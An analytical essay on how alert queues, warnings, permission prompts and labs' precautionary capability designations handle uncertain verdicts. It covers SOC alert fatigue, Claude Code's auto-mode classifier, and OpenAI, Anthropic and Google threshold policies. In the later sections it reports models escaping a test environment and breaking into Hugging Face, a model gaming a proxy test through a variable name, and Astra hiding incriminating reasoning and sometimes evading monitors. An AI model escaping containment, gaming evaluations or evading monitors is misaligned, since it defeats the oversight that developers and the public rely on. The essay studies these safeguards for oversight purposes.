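The labelled alert joins a queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. A first-tier analyst makes an initial judgement, often by following a written procedure called a runbook or playbook. If the activity looks harmless, the analyst closes the alert. Otherwise, a second-tier analyst investigates further and may have the affected machine disconnected.

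A medium-severity alert is much like a middle verdict from a release gate. Somebody should look at it, but other work comes first.

### What the queue does to medium alerts

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security staff and managers. The median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, and the median investigation took about 45 minutes. At that rate, investigating every alert would take about 75 hours of work a day. Kohgadai works for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools to security operations centres (SOCs).

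Suppose that 10 of the 100 alerts are high severity, 30 are medium and 60 are low. One analyst works each of three daily shifts and spends seven hours investigating, so the team has 21 hours, enough for 28 alerts. If analysts always take the most severe alert first, the share of medium alerts they investigate is

(T/t − H) / M,

where T is the team's hours, t is the time per alert, and H and M are the numbers of high and medium alerts. The formula applies as long as the result is between 0 and 1. Small changes have a large effect on the medium group:

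| Situation | High investigated | Medium investigated | Low investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Ten extra high alerts | 20 of 20 | 8 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Each investigation takes an hour | 10 of 10 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Two analysts per shift | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 16 of 60 |

On a normal day 12 medium alerts are left over, so after a week 84 are waiting. If the team takes the oldest medium alerts first, a new one then waits almost five days. By contrast, criminals took only 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they entered to another, according to a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that Kohgadai cites.

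Hiring enough people to read every alert is often unrealistic. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at 10 minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. Ten minutes may be too little, since *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert.

Release engineers who also fix live incidents are in the same position, because a held version will always look less urgent than a system that is down. The team could set aside a few hours a week for holds so that they don't compete with incidents, but this would work only if those hours were enough to handle the holds the gate produces.

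### An alert that waited 58 hours

A delay can end very badly, as one did at the British outsourcing company Capita. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated and published its findings in a *Penalty Notice* (2025).

On 22 March 2023, a Capita employee accidentally downloaded a malicious file. Within 10 minutes, security software detected it and created a "P2 – High" alert, the second most serious level. The alert identified the device, mentioned "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation" in plain English, and pointed to the right runbook. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour, but it took 58 hours to quarantine the device. The attacker took over an administrator's account in just over four hours and later stole data about 6.7 million people. Capita agreed to pay £14 million for its slow response and for weak controls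 on movement within its network.

Capita's SOC had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of P2 alerts in every month since November 2022. Capita said it had been dealing with an unusually high number of alerts, and the number of P2 alerts per day had doubled in March compared with the previous six months. But the SOC did worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. It often had only one analyst per shift. The ICO cites studies suggesting three to five per shift for a SOC with about 200 alerts a day. With eight-hour shifts, that allows 22 to 36 minutes per alert, compared with about seven minutes for one analyst per shift.

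The findings don't show that an analyst read the alert and dismissed it. Capita said its software had stopped the suspicious process and that the SOC had raised a ticket to remove the laptop from the network, though the ICO found this hard to reconcile with the company's earlier answers. Either way, the SOC couldn't isolate the laptop automatically, so the attack continued until a person acted. The alert also stayed at P2 after the software had identified tools that often precede ransomware, although the ICO thought it should have been raised to P1. A release team could avoid a similar failure to escalate by having a hold become a block when new evidence arrives or a deadline passes.

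Before thieves stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013, the company's security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore picked up an alarm about the malware and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022, *99% False Positives*). Target's security staff had turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Many SOCs avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could then interrupt the business.

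### How many alerts nobody investigates

Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which no analyst makes a decision, but their review of 119 publications found little evidence from working security operations centers. Recent figures for this rate come mostly from companies that sell a remedy. CIO Dive reports on a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by the AI company Crogl, and Techzine reports on a survey by the security company Vectra AI.

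| Survey | People surveyed | Alerts per day | Alerts not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security | 250 | Median about 100, mean near 1,000 | 28% |
| Ponemon for Crogl | 649 | 4,330 | 63% |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% |

The surveys probably don't mean the same thing by "alert" or "investigate". An organisation in the Ponemon survey that investigated 37% of 4,330 alerts for 45 minutes each would need about 150 analysts on duty every day, so many of those investigations must be brief or automated. A substantial share of alerts, perhaps a quarter to two-thirds, probably gets no proper investigation.

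In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to be serious. Severity labels still seem useful. In vendor data in The Hacker News (2026), only about 1% of confirmed incidents came from alerts first labelled low-severity or informational. But a SOC that never opens its low-severity alerts can't check this for itself, because it won't find the attacks among them.

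The usual statistics of a security operations center (SOC) don't show whether alerts are going unread. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that the number of incidents handled has been the most common SOC measure for ten years. A team can raise that number while its unread alerts accumulate. Release teams could make the same mistake by counting how many holds they clear. They would learn more from the share of holds that somebody cleared without opening a failed case.

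### True alarms that don't matter

Low precision is the usual explanation for unread alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite a study of one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, though the detection rules were not necessarily wrong to raise the rest.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security operations center (SOC) practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, mostly in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. One lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99%. When the researchers asked what people meant by "false positive", many described alarms that had correctly detected what the rule was written to detect, which one interviewee called "benign triggers". For example, a rule may correctly detect an outdated version of Java on hundreds of machines at a company that deliberately keeps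 it because older software needs it.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. They base this on analysts' experience, as nobody counted and classified the alarms. Separating benign triggers from false alarms is still useful because they need different remedies. An engineer can correct a rule that detects something that isn't there. With a benign trigger, someone has to decide whether the company accepts the risk, and record the decision so that analysts don't have to make it again every week.

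A third type is harder to fix. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", and each sale set off an alarm for an attack that uses the database command of the same name. The SOC couldn't turn off the rule because it also caught real attacks. A release check that searches an agent's answers for forbidden phrases could have the same problem.

Analysts needed to know a lot about the organisation to recognise harmless alarms. One team spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another could not explain why a customer had no traffic on Fridays until it realised the customer worked a different week. Someone reviewing an AI agent held for review would similarly need to know, for example, that the refund policy had recently changed.

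The interviewees trusted alarms more when they had written the rules themselves, combining several sources of evidence to suit the organisation. They had little respect for commercial tools that explained an alarm in one vague sentence. A custom rule can also catch what a vendor misses. CIO Dive reports that a rule named "Big Yellow Taxi", written by US State Department staff, alerted the department to an intrusion into its Microsoft systems before Microsoft knew of it.

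Even good analysts may struggle to explain their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) assessed real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether the alarm was a real problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely justify the decision correctly. A release team that keeps reviewers' written reasons should therefore be careful about reusing them, because an approval can be right for this version even if the stated reason would lead to a bad decision on the next one.

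### Browser warnings

Web browsers show warnings to people with no security training and no colleague to ask. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured responses to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), and about a quarter of Chrome's. The browsers differed much more on SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the real site. Users clicked through a third of these in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

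Both browsers warned about the same kind of problem, so the design of the warning probably explains some of that gap. But the browsers also had different users, and Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site by default, whereas Chrome showed the warning again. Felt and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, separated some of these causes by showing Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, which closed only part of the gap.

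*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt et al., 2015) describes a later, more effective redesign that made returning to safety the prominent button and hid the option to continue behind another link. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The team also wanted users to understand the warning better, but said that the redesign failed at this.

Warning design can change what people do without improving their judgement. That may be good enough for a browser, since users usually lose little by turning back. But a release reviewer has to tell a dangerous version from a harmless one, and a prominent "reject" button doesn't help with that. Changing the default is more useful for release gates, because holding a release until somebody has opened the failed cases makes approval the option that takes effort.

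In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people viewing security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, but dropped less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

Vance, Anderson and colleagues (2018) found in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week, though it partly recovered overnight. They also ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings for phone apps. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings kept changing.

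These results show that people can tire of a warning even when the share of true warnings stays the same, but not that a team should keep redesigning its warnings. If 92% of holds are harmless, a new colour may get an engineer to look again, but the engineer will still usually find nothing wrong.

### Permission prompts from coding agents

AI coding agents produce warnings even faster. Claude Code writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that by default the agent used to ask for approval before every file change and every command. Each request was a small middle verdict, because the agent had to wait for the user's decision before it could either proceed or give up.

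Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Plans are easier to judge than lines of code, and there are fewer of them. But users may also reject a plan because they want something different, even if they see no danger in it.

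In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits the research on repetition, but repetition can't be the main cause, since about 83% of testers missed the dangerous command even early on. The prompts interrupted testers mid-task and required them to judge a technical command, and nearly all the earlier requests had been harmless. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own projects.

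Many users were already avoiding the prompts. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. SOC teams do something similar. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of respondents had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts. Claude Code users could already run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from anything it could damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

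In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which replaces most approval prompts, the default on several of its plans. A second model, a classifier, checks Claude's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, are always blocked in auto mode, and the user can't approve them there.

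The classifier blocked 937 of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had missed. Asking the testers to check everything the classifier let through would have stopped only those six of the remaining 116 dangerous commands. In the earlier cost example, human review was not worth having when reviewers caught fewer than 22% of unsafe systems. The consequences of a bad command are different, but it is hard to make a case for the old prompts when the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

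The evidence from real use is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work in each. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The main drawback for users is that the classifier sometimes blocks a harmless action, but Anthropic puts that rate at only about 0.4% in real use. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

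The classifier also missed some of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used to test it, though its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. With the routine requests gone, reviewers should have fewer decisions to make and more time for each, but the study didn't test whether this makes them better at spotting dangerous commands.

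## When a lab cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold

AI labs seldom prove that a new model is dangerous. More often, their tests are inconclusive and the lab makes a precautionary designation, treating the model as over a capability threshold because it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. This designation is the most important middle verdict for frontier models, and the lab's own policy usually specifies what should happen next.

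### From a test score to a release

A lab can't safely test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so it uses proxies, which are less dangerous tasks that need similar skills. For each proxy, it picks a score that would suggest the model may have crossed the threshold. If the model scores well below that level on every proxy, the lab will usually conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold. If it scores higher on some, or the tests have become too easy to be informative, the lab looks for other evidence, such as trials supervised by experts. If the lab still can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, it applies the safeguards that the threshold requires, checks whether they work, and releases the model with them.

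OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a good example from biology. Astra was the company's most capable public model when it came out in September 2026. OpenAI has two thresholds in this field. A model has High capability if it could help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It has Critical capability if it could, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. On questions about errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48%, above the 36% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. It fell short on all four of the newer tests for Critical capability:

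| What the model has to predict | Astra's best score | Score that would suggest Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells will assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Most of these gaps look wide, but OpenAI says the levels in the last column are preliminary and, for three of the tests, difficult to set. For those three, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Proxy tests can also have simple design flaws. In an older test, which OpenAI has retired, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a variable's name included the phrase "single_true".

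### When safeguards can settle the matter

A lab that can't rule out a crossing still has to decide whether to release the model. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards does 100 units of harm. Suppose also that the release is worth 12 units to the lab and its users, and that the safeguards reduce this benefit by 5 units but prevent 80% of the harm. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, releasing it is worth 12 − 100p without the safeguards and 7 − 20p with them, while withholding it is worth 0. The lab should add the safeguards once p is above about 0.06, and withhold the model once p is above 0.35.

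"We cannot rule it out" could describe a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, so those words alone don't justify a release. But if the lab's safeguards would prevent more than 93% of the harm in this example, even from a model that had certainly crossed the threshold, releasing the model would be better than withholding it whatever the probability p that it has crossed. Nobody would then need to establish exactly what the model can do.

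After a precautionary designation, a lab therefore has to show that its safeguards work, rather than that the model lacks dangerous abilities. If the evidence for the safeguards is weak, treating the model as dangerous doesn't make the release safe.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This version dropped the lower levels, including "medium". A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

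A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. It may find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by experts to draw out the ability or tests by an outside organisation. The framework doesn't list precautionary designation among these options, though it doesn't present the list as complete. In practice the designation combines two of them, because OpenAI treats the model as having crossed the threshold while the evidence remains inconclusive.

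The group then judges the safeguards separately. If it is confident that they are sufficient, it can recommend release. It can also ask for more tests of them, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. So a model can get a middle verdict on its abilities and another on its safeguards.

The group only advises on these decisions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, although the company's board can reverse the leadership's decisions. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which probably favours a conditional release over a refusal.

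The framework is also vague about how good the safeguards must be. They have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the examples in its appendix are explicitly not a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter about doubtful cases. The company had to show that a new model was sufficiently far below a threshold, allowing for improvements that people might make to it after training. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so it couldn't avoid the stronger safeguards by saying that it needed more evidence.

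### The first two cases

Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model that crossed it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In one trial, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model.

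Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on the day it announced the decision. The protections included classifiers that check conversations for help with such weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's servers, which make the model harder to steal. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, raised scores in the trial by a factor of about 1.7, and Anthropic judged that it did not need these protections. Most users of Opus 4 would hardly have noticed the protections, because the classifiers covered a narrow range of topics.

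Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It monitored conversations in two stages, with a quick check for relevant topics and a closer check of anything the first flagged.

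OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that in June 2025 it had outlined the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the threshold. That work was largely finished when the agent was ready, so the designation may not have delayed the launch much.

Later designations cost even less. If the safeguards in the cost example already exist and cost only 1 to apply to the next model, they are worth using once p is above about 0.01. OpenAI also treated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology and gave it the safeguards already in use for GPT-5. This is sensible, but it gives the company little reason to find out whether such a model has crossed the threshold, and if the company doesn't find out, nobody outside it can tell whether the risk is growing.

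### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the crossing as clear when he wrote on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported.

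The safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and a programme that gave vetted users access to advanced capabilities. The framework also requires protections against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared not to have put these protections in place before deployment. The group argued that the company had broken a California law that bars AI developers from making misleading statements about their compliance.

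OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model with High cyber capability needs the extra protections only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on proxy tests and assessments by its own experts.

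The framework's text fits the Midas Project's reading better. The phrase about autonomy appears in a table that lists risks in one column and required safeguards in another. It is in the risk column, in a passage on how a model might get around OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. But a lab may meet that requirement by showing that the model can't act autonomously, so OpenAI's evidence would be relevant on either reading.

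The two readings lead to different outcomes when the evidence on autonomy is weak. If the requirement always applies, OpenAI has to make a convincing case that the model lacks autonomy or add the protections. If it applies only to autonomous models, OpenAI can avoid it with weak tests that find no autonomy. OpenAI had chosen caution when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but it accepted proxy tests as sufficient evidence on autonomy.

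The question came up again in July 2026, after unreleased OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its internal safeguards against misalignment. In August, OpenAI said that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every use of models with tools. The disputed protections were supposed to address this kind of risk, though these events don't prove that OpenAI broke its rule in February.

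### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 people

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex and decided that it was below a threshold for AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months. The company acknowledged that it had become harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

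A survey of 16 people is weak evidence that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The respondents also worked for the company whose model they were judging.

Anthropic made the verdict matter less by doing much of the extra work anyway. When it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to assess the sabotage risk of more capable successors to the standard required for models that cross this threshold. It published such a report for Opus 4.6. That seems better than arguing at length over whether the model was just above or below an unclear threshold, as long as the lab finishes the assessment before relying on it.

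### Astra, from doubt to release

The Astra case is the fullest public record of a precautionary designation, partly because OpenAI announced its doubts before it had resolved them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models break into Hugging Face. OpenAI later pauses some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. |
| August 6 | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. |
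| August 7 | It announces this and pauses Astra work that does not meet new security requirements. |
| August 18 | Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads are still on hold. |
| August 28 | It restarts the large training run. |
| September 1 | It confirms that Astra is Critical and says that the safeguards are sufficient for release. |
| September 3 | It releases Astra. |

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. In early August, OpenAI concluded from several days of test results and expert opinions that it could not rule out that a model was Critical.

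By September OpenAI had direct evidence. In one trial, its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find a way in, without offering any ideas of their own. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

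The automated test results were consistent with this but harder to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

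Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could probably have argued that success against one browser and one operating system did not amount to "many" critical systems. To its credit, it chose the more cautious interpretation.

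### What OpenAI changed before the release

Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted Astra's stored files, isolated higher-risk work from the internet, and began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. It also required staff to run alignment tests before using new versions of the model. According to OpenAI, monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the public version, a second system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task that looks unauthorised. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security work would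 get access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days.

Astra's limits on advanced cyber use resembled those already placed on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a demonstration attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders. The corresponding figures for Sol were 5% and 90%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

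The new monitoring also has weaknesses. It runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitoring stops it, and it can't automatically pause some requests from developers' own software. OpenAI also relied on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and that reasoning became less dependable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in ordinary tests, so the overall risk may still have fallen.

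### Whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt

If a model has Critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework didn't contain such a standard. Its appendix covered only the High level, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical.

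OpenAI did not complete the revision in time. On August 18 it still described the revision as future work. Its September 1 announcement confirming that Astra was Critical linked to the update page for the April 2025 framework. Almost four weeks after the release, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training runs.

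OpenAI may have set its requirements internally. It says it restarted the large training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and it prepared a confidential report on Astra's safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on that report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary describes what OpenAI did for Astra, but by the time of the release the company had not published the general standard for Critical models that its framework anticipated.

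OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra workloads but continued some training and testing under the stricter controls. The company could argue that the instruction to halt applies only once a model has reached Critical, and that it wasn't sure until the end of August that Astra had. The framework partly supports this argument, because it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only expects to become Critical but doesn't require the company to stop work on them.

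If that reading is right, the middle verdict gave OpenAI more freedom than a clear crossing would have. For almost four weeks, the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold was enough to require stronger safeguards but not a full halt. By the time OpenAI confirmed the crossing, it had also declared the safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, failing to rule out a crossing would have had the same consequences as a crossing.

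### A real condition or a slower pass

The argument that the verdict mattered rests on what OpenAI changed from August 7. It extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, stopped work that did not meet the new requirements, and strengthened the safeguards for users. A White House official told Axios that the company had told the administration about "plans to delay the release", according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

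On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High in cybersecurity, with the same safeguards as the earlier GPT-5.6 models. It gave stronger safeguards to Astra, a model from the same family that had a Critical designation. The label therefore seems to have affected how OpenAI released Astra, though Astra was also more capable and might have received some extra protection under any label.

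The verdict's effects are hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to that incident, which did not involve Astra. Some of the network isolation and monitoring also began as a response to the incident. After agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI would probably have tightened its security even if Astra's test scores had been lower.

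There is less evidence that the verdict could have stopped the release. On August 7, OpenAI was still testing whether its safeguards were "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities". It did not say publicly what result would have led it to withhold the model. The release came only 28 days after the first conclusion, and outsiders cannot calculate how long the delay was because OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand.

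In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a good sign. She argued that labs should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of delaying for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate but said its strength would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment. Those pressures were considerable because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

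Most likely, Astra's release was never in much doubt, but its conditions were. Astra launched with stronger protections than a model below the threshold would have had, so the verdict did more than slow down approval. In practice, it meant that OpenAI had to finish the safeguards before launch. Whether the verdict could also have stopped the launch is unknown, because OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and never had to choose between following its framework and releasing the model.

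The other cases don't answer that question either, because the lab released the model in each of them. This is partly a selection effect, because labs publish long reports about the models they release and may say nothing about one they abandon. But a lab that wanted outsiders to believe in its thresholds could announce in advance what evidence about the safeguards would make it hold a model back.

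### After Astra

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Sol and Luna were more routine. It treated both models as High in biology and cybersecurity, as it had their GPT-5.6 counterparts, and reused the existing safeguards. It didn't test Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-6 models, for Critical biological capability because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol. This saves effort, and it is reasonable as long as the comparison covers the abilities that matter for a Critical rating.

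An incident, rather than a threshold, prompted OpenAI's next pause. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. It now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The earlier review may be more useful for doubtful cases because it happens before the company has announced a product or promised it to customers.

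## Early-warning tiers below the limit

A precautionary designation tends to come late, when the model is nearly finished and the lab wants to release it. Some developers also have a lower tier with its own duties, so they can start working on safeguards while a model is still below the limit. Google DeepMind has the most detailed published system. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Google also uses alert thresholds to detect when a model may be approaching one of these levels. Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" for less severe harm.

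### How early an alert should come

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early-warning evaluations", which test for the abilities that specific threats would require. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is substantially more capable. It may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those limited to a few trusted testers. A model could therefore cross a critical level between assessments, so Google sets alert thresholds to guard against this.

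The faster models improve, the further below the critical level an alert should be. Suppose a dangerous model would score 80 on some test, scores rise by up to 15 points between assessments, and a result can be 5 points too low. The alert should then be at 60. If scores start rising by up to 25 points, an alert at 60 comes too late and the lab should lower it to 50. Google says it may adjust its alert thresholds, or test more often, for this reason.

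When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. It consults internal and external experts as needed for the assessment. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

Raising the alert threshold can be the right response. In the example, experts might examine a model that scored 62 and find that many of the questions have little to do with real attacks, so that a dangerous model would score 90 instead of 80. Raising the alert to 70 would then keep the same margin. But a company could also raise the threshold because the alert was inconvenient, and the framework doesn't require it to publish the change.

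### Tracked levels

Unlike an alert threshold, which marks closeness to a critical level, a Tracked Capability Level marks a smaller harm that matters in its own right. Google has two. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to understand and use the details of its own deployment.

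| | Alert threshold | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | A critical level may be reached before the next assessment | Risk of significant harm without safeguards | Risk of severe harm without safeguards |
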